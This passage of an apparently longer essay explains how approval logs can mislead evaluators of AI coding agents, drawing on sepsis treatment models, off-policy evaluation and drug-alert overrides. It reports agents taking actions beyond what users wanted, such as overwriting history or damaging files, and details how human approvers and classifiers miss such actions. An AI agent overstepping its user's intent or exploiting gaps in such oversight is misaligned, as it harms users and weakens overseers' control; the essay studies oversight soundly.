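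So twenty blocked actions would be enough to detect knowledge as strong as this approver's, but they would give a less precise estimate of the bias than the 200 rejections checked in the earlier example.

The pairing test adds information when the log contains many kinds of action, because it shows whether the gap persists between actions with the same record. Among the bleeding patients, for example, about 3% of those whom doctors sent home had an adverse outcome, compared with 42% of all patients. But a rule that sent home everyone with a score of zero would have produced nearly the same gap, so most of the gap could have come from recorded facts. The 42 pairs, however, are evidence of a difference that reweighting by the nine facts would miss.

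The result depends on how much the log records. If it identifies a command only as "Bash", the test might pair a harmless test run with a database deletion. An approver who only read the command would then appear to have hidden knowledge, and in a sense she would, because the log omits the command. If the log contains every command in full, few pairs will be identical, and the evaluator will have to decide which differences to ignore. Alur and colleagues warn that their method works poorly when the record contains many facts.

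Another option is to ask for judgements that have no effect. An organisation could let an agent run reversible commands in a test environment and ask an approver beforehand which ones she would block. Every command would then have an outcome that her answer couldn't influence. However, she might take less care when nothing depends on her answer, and she might know less about the test environment than about the live system.

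### Applying the radiology design to approvals

An organisation could run an experiment like the one with radiologists without executing any actions. It would choose a source of information, such as the team's chat channel, and show the same proposals to approvers with and without access to it. The difference between their decisions would show how much the channel contributes. The approval experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* had much the same structure, and participants who saw the added facts approved fewer unsafe requests.

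Such an experiment still needs a way to decide which actions would have been errors. The researchers can write the proposals themselves and so know which are harmful, but invented proposals may not resemble the agent's real ones. They can instead ask a panel of senior engineers to judge real proposals. That raises the same difficulty as with the radiologists, because approvers and a panel who had all read the chat might agree even when both were wrong.

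If the chat turns out to matter, the organisation can start recording the relevant messages with each proposal. The experiment can't measure the value of an engineer's hunches or experience with a system, because nobody can withhold them from her. The evaluator would need the pairing test and the outcomes of some blocked actions to detect that kind of knowledge.

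## A sepsis treatment policy judged from doctors' records

Intensive-care researchers have already tried to estimate, from records of human decisions, how well a computer would perform if it made the decisions itself. Many agent evaluators would like to do the same. The researchers' best-known attempt concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Practice varies widely, and a patient may need a new dosing decision every few hours.

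### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), presented a program that recommends doses of both treatments. They built it with reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding the decisions that lead to the highest total reward over time. The training data came from 17,083 admissions to the intensive-care units of an American teaching hospital. The model has four parts:

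- **State:** The researchers summarised each patient every four hours, for up to 72 hours, using 48 facts such as vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatment. They grouped these summaries into 750 clusters, and the program treats all patients in a cluster as alike.
- **Action:** There are 25 possible actions, which combine five dose levels of fluid with five of vasopressor.
- **Transitions:** For each state and action, the model holds the share of patients who moved to each other state over the next four hours.
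- **Reward:** A patient who was alive after 90 days counts as +100, and one who died counts as −100.

The program used these parts to calculate a policy, a rule that gives the best action for every state. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions with different clusters and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, measuring survival to discharge because 90-day survival wasn't available.

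On a scale from −100 to +100, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' decisions and 84.5 for the program's. Those values would correspond to death rates of about 22% and 8%. The conversion is rough, since 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital. The program recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

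None of these patients received treatment from the program. The researchers estimated the figure of 84.5 from the outcomes of patients whom doctors treated, so its accuracy depends on the estimation method.

### Weighting patients by how likely their treatment was

Off-policy evaluation uses data produced by one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. Komorowski and colleagues did this with importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment was likely under the new policy but unlikely under the doctors' habits.

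Suppose 200 patients have sepsis, 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill, and doctors decide whether to give each one a drug. Within each group, the choice is random.

| | Patients | Received the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 100 | 80 | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 20 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The drug helps both groups. If everyone received it, 45 patients would die, and if nobody did, 60 would. Under the doctors' mixed practice, 51 died.

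An analyst can recover the first two figures from the recorded decisions and outcomes if the record also shows severity. Each patient's weight is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that the doctors would. Under a policy of treating everyone, a treated patient has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 if severely ill and 1/0.2 = 5 if mildly ill, and an untreated patient has a weight of zero. The weighted deaths total 32 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 45. Under a policy of treating nobody, treated patients have a weight of zero, and untreated patients have a weight of 5 if severely ill and 1.25 if mildly ill. The weighted deaths total 10 × 5 + 8 × 1.25 = 60.

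Now suppose the doctors judged severity by looking at the patients and nobody wrote it down. The analyst sees 200 identical records in which half the patients received the drug, so every weight is 1/0.5 = 2. The estimated deaths become 33 × 2 = 66 for treating everyone and 18 × 2 = 36 for treating nobody. The analyst would conclude that withholding the drug from everyone would prevent 15 of the 51 deaths that occurred under the doctors' care, when it would actually cause nine more.

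The error comes from the denominator of the weight. It has to account for severity even though neither policy does, because the doctors' probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, not 0.5. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, make this point for policies that can't use some of the facts in the historical data, for instance because the law forbids it. The denominator has to include those facts even if the numerator omits them, or the weighted average will generally be wrong. Their correction needs a log that contains the facts, so it can't help when the doctors never recorded them.

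When treatment involves several decisions, the analyst multiplies the ratios:

w = ∏ₜ πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the action at step t, sₜ is the recorded state, πₑ is the new policy and π_b is the doctors' behaviour. An omitted fact can now distort the weight at every step.

### Severity and the direction of the bias

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes confounding by severity of illness. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so an analyst who doesn't adjust for severity may conclude that a helpful treatment is harmful.

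The same mechanism makes an agent look safe in an approval log. Giving no drugs corresponds to removing approval, because each extends to risky cases an option that people had reserved mainly for safe ones. In the drug example, half the patients received the drug. Without it, 42% of them would have died, compared with 18% of the patients who went untreated. By the bias identity, the estimated death rate for treating nobody is therefore 12 percentage points too low.

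Other omissions bias the estimate in the opposite direction. An undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the first antibiotics, so patients who get them late may be sicker to begin with. Antibiotics would then look more effective than they are. Doctors also stop drugs when a dying patient moves to comfort care. If the record omits that decision, stopping the drugs looks more dangerous than it was, because the patient dies soon afterwards. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) warn in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* that a policy learned from such records may copy the withdrawal of treatment and make unsafe recommendations.

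### Why giving no drugs scored so well

The 2018 article included a policy of giving no drugs for comparison. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that this policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions in most of the 500 versions. They argued that either the model or the evaluation must be flawed.

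Gottesman and colleagues had already found the same thing in a similar set of sepsis patients. Their paper appeared a few months before the article on the AI Clinician and shares three authors with it, including Komorowski, so it is a warning about the general approach and not a reply. With one common form of importance weighting, never treating anyone appeared to be the best of the four policies they compared. The weight given to a patient falls to zero as soon as a doctor does something a fixed policy would not have done, so the no-treatment policy was judged only on patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and these patients were at lower risk.

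In principle, the weights should correct for this. If some very sick patients had gone without drugs, and the states captured how sick they were, those few would have received large weights and lowered the estimate. The good score for giving no drugs suggests that the states missed some of the severity, that hardly any very sick patients went without drugs, or both.

Other policies also have too few matching patients. When Gottesman and colleagues evaluated a policy their program had learned, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often did in each state left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

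Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician benefited in the same way. If it recommends something unusual for a patient who then dies, that death hardly counts in its estimate but counts fully against the doctors. Its estimate therefore mostly leaves out the hard cases.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs was meaningless, because it covered only the healthiest patients. But they denied that the same fault explained their program's score. A program that had only learned from healthy untreated patients would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the program's recommended action for more than 5% of patients, so it wasn't relying on treatments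 that doctors had rarely tried.

The reply is persuasive about vasopressors, because confounding by severity should make them look harmful, yet the program recommended more of them. It is less persuasive about fluids, because confounding could also lead the program to recommend less fluid if sicker patients had received more of it. Evidence from outside the records gives both recommendations some support. Komorowski and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which patient outcomes suggested a benefit from restricting fluids, and another in which earlier vasopressors controlled shock more often. Neither result shows that the program's particular doses would save lives, or that the estimate of 84.5 is right.

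### Information lost between the bedside and the model

Some of what the doctors knew was in the hospital's records but not in the model's states. Jeter and colleagues give the example of a patient whose blood pressure collapses and recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within four hours. The summary for that period could show normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor. The model might have learned from such cases that vasopressors help patients with normal blood pressure, which is another possible reason it recommended them so often.

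Grouping patients into clusters loses more information, so severity can be a hidden confounder for the model even if a nurse recorded every sign of it. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process from four different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the program, using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments, and described one patient for whom their version recommended nothing during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on a small part of the data, and that one patient proves little. They added that the doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours with little increase in vasopressors, probably because of "external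 factors". That guess is reasonable, but it implies that the doctors were acting on something the data didn't show.

### Lower mortality when the doses matched

The 2018 article's second kind of evidence was a comparison of actual and recommended doses. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose as the doses moved further above or below them.

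Gottesman and colleagues had seen this U-shaped pattern with their own program. They then drew the same graph for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone, and both also produced U shapes. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. When the recommended dose is zero, the distance from it is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive larger doses. The other policies gave similar curves because most of their dose levels were tiny compared with the largest doses in the data.

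The AI Clinician's graph could therefore reflect how sick the patients were rather than how good the recommendations were. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another weakness. They had averaged the difference between the given and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

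### Hidden confounding at one decision and at many

Researchers can check an off-policy estimate only by trying the policy, and a simulator lets them do that without real patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag hid patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from a program that was learning to treat simulated sepsis. Importance weighting and a second evaluation method both gave optimistic estimates of the learned policy, but it performed poorly when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

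Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, used the same simulator to ask how much hidden confounding it would take to overturn a comparison between two policies. The policies differed only in that one always gave antibiotics on arrival and the other never did. Giving antibiotics was truly better.

The researchers measured confounding by Γ, the largest factor by which an unrecorded fact can change the odds of treatment for patients with the same record, so Γ = 1 means no confounding. In their simulation, Γ = 2 meant that doctors gave antibiotics to about 59% of patients with a favourable hidden factor and 41% of the others. With Γ = 5, the shares were about 69% and 31%. Because patients with the favourable factor were more likely to recover anyway, ordinary off-policy evaluation exaggerated the benefit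 of antibiotics, whereas confounding by severity would understate it.

The comparison was fairly robust when the hidden factor affected only the first decision. Namkoong and colleagues used data generated with Γ = 5 to calculate the worst and best possible results for each policy under different assumed values of Γ. Antibiotics remained the better choice until the assumed Γ reached 5.6. When the limits were calculated with a simpler, more conservative method, that conclusion failed at 1.75, so the apparent robustness depends largely on the method.

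The result is very different if the hidden factor affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which treatment has no effect at all. Half of the patients will recover whatever happens, and at each step doctors are somewhat more likely to treat those who will. For a policy of always treating, the estimated recovery rate after T decisions is

Γ^(T/2) / (1 + Γ^(T/2)).

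With Γ = 2, the estimated rate is 59% after one decision, 85% after five and 99% after 13, although the true rate is always 50%. More data would not correct this error. The researchers call off-policy evaluation almost always unreliable under these conditions. They don't settle the case where hidden factors affect between two and five decisions, because their method of calculating limits doesn't extend to it.

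The figure of 5.6 is therefore little reassurance about the AI Clinician. Namkoong and colleagues assumed that after the first antibiotics, a trained team follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. Doctors have no agreed protocol for the exact doses of fluid and vasopressor. The patients in the AI Clinician's data had about 14 four-hour periods each, and a doctor who notices that a patient looks worse than their recorded measurements may act on that impression in many of those periods.

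An approver's knowledge can also last through many decisions. A developer who has heard about the audit will remember it for the whole session. This matters most if the evaluator wants to know how whole sessions would end without approval. If the approver rejects one action in ten, independently of the others, only about 4% of sessions with 30 actions will contain no rejection. Only those sessions show what happens when nobody intervenes, and the approver probably knew of no problem during them. Judging each action separately avoids multiplying weights across a session, but each action's error rate is still biased.

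### Tests with doctors and patients

Komorowski and colleagues said in both 2018 and 2019 that the AI Clinician needed prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients as doctors treat them. In their reply, they called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

Some later studies have examined how doctors respond to the program's advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which doctors considered 24 patient scenarios. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that models of this kind could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%, but adds that researchers still need to find out whether doctors working with such a model do better than doctors alone. The 84.5 doesn't answer that question, because it describes a program whose recommendations doctors always follow. A doctor who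 can override the program can use knowledge missing from the data, but may also introduce her own mistakes.

To address the statistical problem, Liao and colleagues propose combining several datasets with instrumental variables or recorded stand-ins for the missing factor, and they support the method with numerical experiments. The method's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the datasets are related, so an analyst would still need outside knowledge to justify using it.

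Researchers have tested a different kind of sepsis program in hospitals, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which alerts clinicians to patients who may have sepsis but doesn't choose doses. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters at several sites. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they left it unaddressed.

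The review presents this as rare prospective evidence of a benefit, but the clinicians' own decisions determined which group each patient was in. They may have responded fastest to patients who looked worst, which would hide part of the benefit, or been slow with patients whose other illnesses made sepsis hard to recognise, which would exaggerate it. Collecting the data prospectively doesn't remove that confounding, but assigning the alerts at random would, because the clinicians' knowledge could then no longer affect who was in each group.

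## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Users of Claude Code reject only about 3% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Bail judges, by contrast, jail enough defendants for the judges' private knowledge to distort their records considerably. The Anthropic report also describes an experiment on how often people notice a dangerous command.

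The company's August 2026 post explains why new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The company was explaining a change to its own product, so it had a reason to present manual approval as weak.

### What a 3% rejection rate can hide

According to the August post, users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. At 97% approval, hidden screening can conceal at most three percentage points of error, because the worst-case range is as wide as the rejection rate.

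Three points is still a lot if errors are rare. Suppose users answer 10,000 prompts and approve 9,700, and 0.5% of the approved actions go wrong. The unsupervised error rate then depends on the 300 rejected actions:

| Share of rejected actions that would have been errors | Errors among all 10,000 | Unsupervised error rate | Share of all errors that users blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.50% | 3% |
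| 10% | 79 | 0.79% | 38% |
| 50% | 199 | 1.99% | 76% |
| 100% | 349 | 3.49% | 86% |

A logged error rate of 0.5% is thus compatible with an unsupervised rate near 3.5%, seven times as high. The unsupervised rate would be that high only if users caught 86% of all errors and never rejected a sound action.

The last column is useful because an experiment can estimate it. If users approve a share a of all proposals and block a share c of the errors, then

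q = a·e₁ / (1 − c).

When c equals the rejection rate, as it does on average under random rejection, the logged error rate is correct.

### A planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful ran if the tester approved it.

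Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If users caught 13.6% of real errors, a logged error rate of 0.5% would imply an unsupervised rate of 0.56%. Users would block about eight of the 56 errors in 10,000 proposals. An evaluator could then treat the logged rate as close to the unsupervised rate, because users would be preventing very few errors. Late in a session, users catch 5% of errors, barely more than the 3% that random rejection would catch.

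The fall from 17% to 5% may exaggerate how much any one person's attention declines. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous prompt. Testers who click through prompts quickly see more of them, so the late group may include more people who never read prompts.

### Attention and outside knowledge

The experiment can't show whether approvers use unrecorded knowledge. The danger was visible in the prompt, so the 13.6% measures how often people read a prompt and react to it. If a log includes the full command, that danger is part of the record X. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they didn't know things an approver might know, such as that auditors need last year's rows or that the test server shares a disk with the live one.

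Inattention limits the use of outside knowledge, since a developer who approves a deletion without reading it can't connect it with the auditors. But a developer may read more carefully than a paid tester when she would have to repair the damage herself, and she may notice a familiar table name. The share of errors she blocks on her own project could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. This suggests that people added almost nothing to the automatic check on the study's commands, which looked dangerous. People with outside knowledge would help most on commands that look harmless. A better test would include a routine-looking command that conflicts with something a team had recently learned, and compare approvers who knew about it with those who didn't.

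The earlier post gives some evidence that such knowledge matters. Anthropic ran its classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier allowed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. An instruction to clean up a pull request, for example, doesn't show whether the user wants the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Even on her first day with a project, the user knows what she meant, but the transcript may not record it.

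### Which prompts people read

An overall approval rate of 97% can result from careless approval of routine commands and careful review of a few others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Only 48% said they read requests carefully. Another 21% said they approve by default, and 34% had become less careful over time.

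The developers were also more careful with some requests than others. In the same survey, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% said they look harder at unexpected requests. While 67% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, 82% were more likely to approve one in an isolated environment. Of these factors, an approval log may record only the type of action. Whether a request was unexpected, for instance, depends on what the developer had in mind.

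Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 prompts are for routine commands and the other 500 are for actions that could change something important. Users reject 1% of the routine commands and 41% of the important actions. That makes 95 + 205 = 300 rejections, so the overall approval rate is still 97%. But the worst-case range for the error rate on the important actions is 41 percentage points wide. An evaluator should therefore calculate the range separately for each kind of action, especially where approvers are likely to know something the agent doesn't.

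*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Although people may overstate their care in surveys, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

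An evaluator also can't assume that approvers screen more carefully where the stakes are higher. For six of the seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. But developers who inspect code changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Only 20% of all respondents said they log or audit agents' actions, so many teams may have no approval log to analyse.

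Even an approver who reads a permission prompt carefully may not see that the action is dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. An approver who already knows the script can block it for reasons that appear in neither the prompt nor the log.

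### Higher catch rates in other studies

People caught a larger share of errors in several other experiments. Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of an assistant's work. Each day contained 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve all the actions one at a time blocked 142 of 238 out-of-scope actions, or 60%.

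These decisions would have changed a log substantially. The participants also approved about 94% of the necessary actions, so out-of-scope actions made up 39% of those the assistant proposed but only 21% of those it carried out. Anyone with the task description could have identified the out-of-scope actions, though, so most of this screening didn't rely on hidden knowledge.

Among the out-of-scope actions, participants were least likely to approve a public post about the user's trip (21%) and most likely to approve a call to the airport to confirm a flight (88%). Many participants may have been glad of the call, in which case approving it was an error only by the study's definition.

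Too many prompts can't be the only reason people approve out-of-scope actions. Another of Yan's groups set rules in advance for whole categories of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. These participants saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. The comparison isn't fully random, since their own rules determined which actions they were asked about.

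*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the review of finished code rather than permission prompts. Its 36 participants wrote Python functions with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect that passed the supplied checks. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, so logs from different approvers could be biased by very different amounts, as with the bail judges.

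When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. An evaluator would therefore learn little about which errors approvers had missed by asking how sure they had been.

The table shows what each catch rate would imply for a log with 97% approval and a 0.5% logged error rate. It includes the earlier approval experiment's conventional prompt, which left out the action's arguments.

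| Study | What people had to notice | Share caught | Implied unsupervised error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | A clearly dangerous command | 5% | 0.51% |
| Anthropic, all testers | A clearly dangerous command | 13.6% | 0.56% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A code defect that passed the checks | 39% | 0.80% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | An unsafe request | 45% | 0.88% |
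| Yan | An action outside the assigned tasks | 60% | 1.20% |

Even the highest of these catch rates leaves the unsupervised rate well below the worst case of 3.5%. Developers probably catch a smaller share in daily work than participants did in the last three studies, where 39% to two-thirds of the items contained an error, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. But none of the studies gave participants the knowledge that comes from working on a project for years.

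People who have relevant knowledge also don't always use it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a web agent to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Residents of Washington State pay a different price, and the agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. Users normally know where they live, but only two participants noticed the assumption. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

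The researchers later tested a display that listed such assumptions with 12 new participants. Accuracy barely changed, from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. These figures are imprecise with so few people, but they give little reason to expect that a clearer prompt alone will get approvers to use what they know.

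In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue, partly from research into older kinds of automation, that long use of agents also erodes the skills and awareness that oversight requires. If they are right, approvers will have less unrecorded knowledge as agents take over more of the work. Approvers would then prevent fewer errors, and the logged error rate would move closer to the unsupervised rate.

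### Plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans. The worst-case range for the rate of bad outcomes is therefore 39 percentage points wide. If 5% of approved plans turned out badly, the rate for all plans could be anywhere from about 3%, if none of the rejected plans would have turned out badly, to about 42%, if all of them would have.

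Developers also have more to contribute when they judge a plan. Wu and colleagues asked why developers intervene while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer had requested (51%). Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. A developer can often spot the first three problems in a plan because she knows what she wants and how the system fits together, and she may have written little of this down.

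Some rejections may only reflect a preference or a wish for a small change, so a 39% rejection rate makes a large bias possible but isn't evidence of one.

Rejecting plans also changes which actions reach the permission prompts. Suppose the developer who knows about the audit rejects a plan to tidy up the customer table. The agent then never proposes the deletion, so the log of permission prompts doesn't include it. The three-point limit applies only to actions that the agent proposes after plan review. An organisation that stopped reviewing both plans and actions could see kinds of errors that had never reached a permission prompt.

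### Comparing manual and automatic approval

Anthropic also compared real manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. It scored how much harm each action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%.

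Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic had warned in an earlier post that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice would have kept their most dangerous work in manual mode, which would make manual approval look worse even if it prevented harm.

The comparison also depends on which sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode produces 63 sessions with serious unintended harm, and the pipeline flags them all. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 automatic ones, the rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the number of harmful sessions is the same. The bias could equally be in the other direction. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the pipeline flagged, or how many there were altogether.

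A model grading a transcript also has no access to permission that someone gave elsewhere. Suppose the auditors have finished, and the team agrees in a meeting that the agent may delete the old rows. The developer approves the command without mentioning the meeting. The transcript shows a deletion from a production database that nobody explicitly requested, so the grader may record serious unintended harm.

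In auto mode, the classifier wouldn't have information about the meeting either and might well block the deletion, so the grader would find no harm. Hidden permission therefore probably adds more false errors to the manual sessions than to the automatic ones. To explain the whole difference, it would have to account for about 62% of the manual cases and none of the automatic ones. That seems unlikely, but it could explain part of the difference, along with the users' choice of mode and the selection of sessions.

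Neither group shows how the agent would behave without any approval. But automatic decisions have one advantage for an evaluator, which is that their inputs can all be recorded. The classifier that Anthropic describes at first received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and the company has since added other facts, such as whether a repository is public. If an organisation records all these inputs, no hidden knowledge influences the classifier's decisions, so they satisfy unconfoundedness.

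The classifier always blocks some actions, which violates positivity and still leaves the evaluator without outcomes for them. Unrecorded human knowledge can also influence the logged decisions again, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

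## Written reasons for overriding drug alerts and rejecting agents' code

If approvers act on information missing from the log, the obvious remedy is to make them write down their reasons. Hospitals have asked doctors for such reasons for many years. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and may show an alert, for instance because the new drug interacts with one the patient already takes. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, and many systems require a reason for an override. Researchers can later compare that reason with the patient's full medical record.

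An override is closer to an approval than to a rejection, because the doctor allows an action that the software flagged. A useful reason would therefore include reassuring information that the software didn't use, such as the patient having taken both drugs together for years without trouble.

### Recorded reasons compared with patients' charts

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied drug-interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts and had to choose from five reasons each time. The researchers picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides at random from each. They judged 68% of these 496 overrides appropriate, then checked whether patients' charts supported the stated reasons for the appropriate ones.

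| Reason chosen | Share of all 496 overrides | What the chart had to show | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 43.9% | The right test, ordered in time | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 16.9% | A changed dose, or monitoring if the alert gave no dose | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 15.7% | Enough time on the newer drug | 63 of 78 (81%) |
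| Other, with no explanation | 16.1% | Any likely reason in the notes | 70 of 80 (88%) |

The two most common reasons are promises about what the doctor will do next, and doctors often didn't keep them. A reader can learn little from these promises about what the doctor knew when she overrode the alert. "Already tolerated" is a claim about the past that someone can look up, and it was true far more often than the promises were kept.

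The last row is harder to interpret. A reviewer who finds a likely reason in the notes can't tell whether the doctor had it in mind. In 47 of the 80 cases, the patient had been prescribed both drugs before. If that was why the doctor overrode the alert, her reason was already in the hospital's files and no reason field was needed to capture it.

The 68% figure also depends on the reasons doctors gave. All 78 "already tolerated" overrides and all 80 unexplained ones were included in the review of appropriate overrides, although the charts did not support 25 of them. If a doctor clicked one of these options, her override seems to have been counted as appropriate before anyone checked the claim. The sample came from the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so others may have given better reasons.

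Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and the studies' reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. These judgments varied partly by type of alert. Reviewers mostly agreed with overrides of drug-allergy alerts but were much more divided about interaction and kidney alerts.

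The lowest figure comes from the same Harvard-affiliated practices. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78% of these alerts, and reviewers judged only 29% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. The most common reason was "patient has tolerated this drug in the past", but reviewers approved of only about a third of the overrides that cited it. Sometimes the reviewers couldn't find evidence for the claim in the chart. Even a true claim may not justify the prescription, because a patient can tolerate a drug for years and then lose kidney function.

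An evaluator reading an approval log would face both problems. If an approver rejects a deletion and writes "the auditors need these rows", someone must find out whether that was true and whether the deletion would have harmed the audit.

### Missing and generic reasons

Many recorded reasons contain nothing to check. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million alerts from two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors overrode 95%. For 38% of the overrides, the entry was "No overridden reason selected". Another 43% had "Physician approved override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. Doctors typed their own text in 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

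Two clinical pharmacists nevertheless judged 244 of 307 sampled overrides (79%) appropriate after reading the patients' records. The sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, so it doesn't give the overall rate for the hospitals, where most alerts were about duplicate drugs. But the result shows that an empty reason field is weak evidence of a bad decision.

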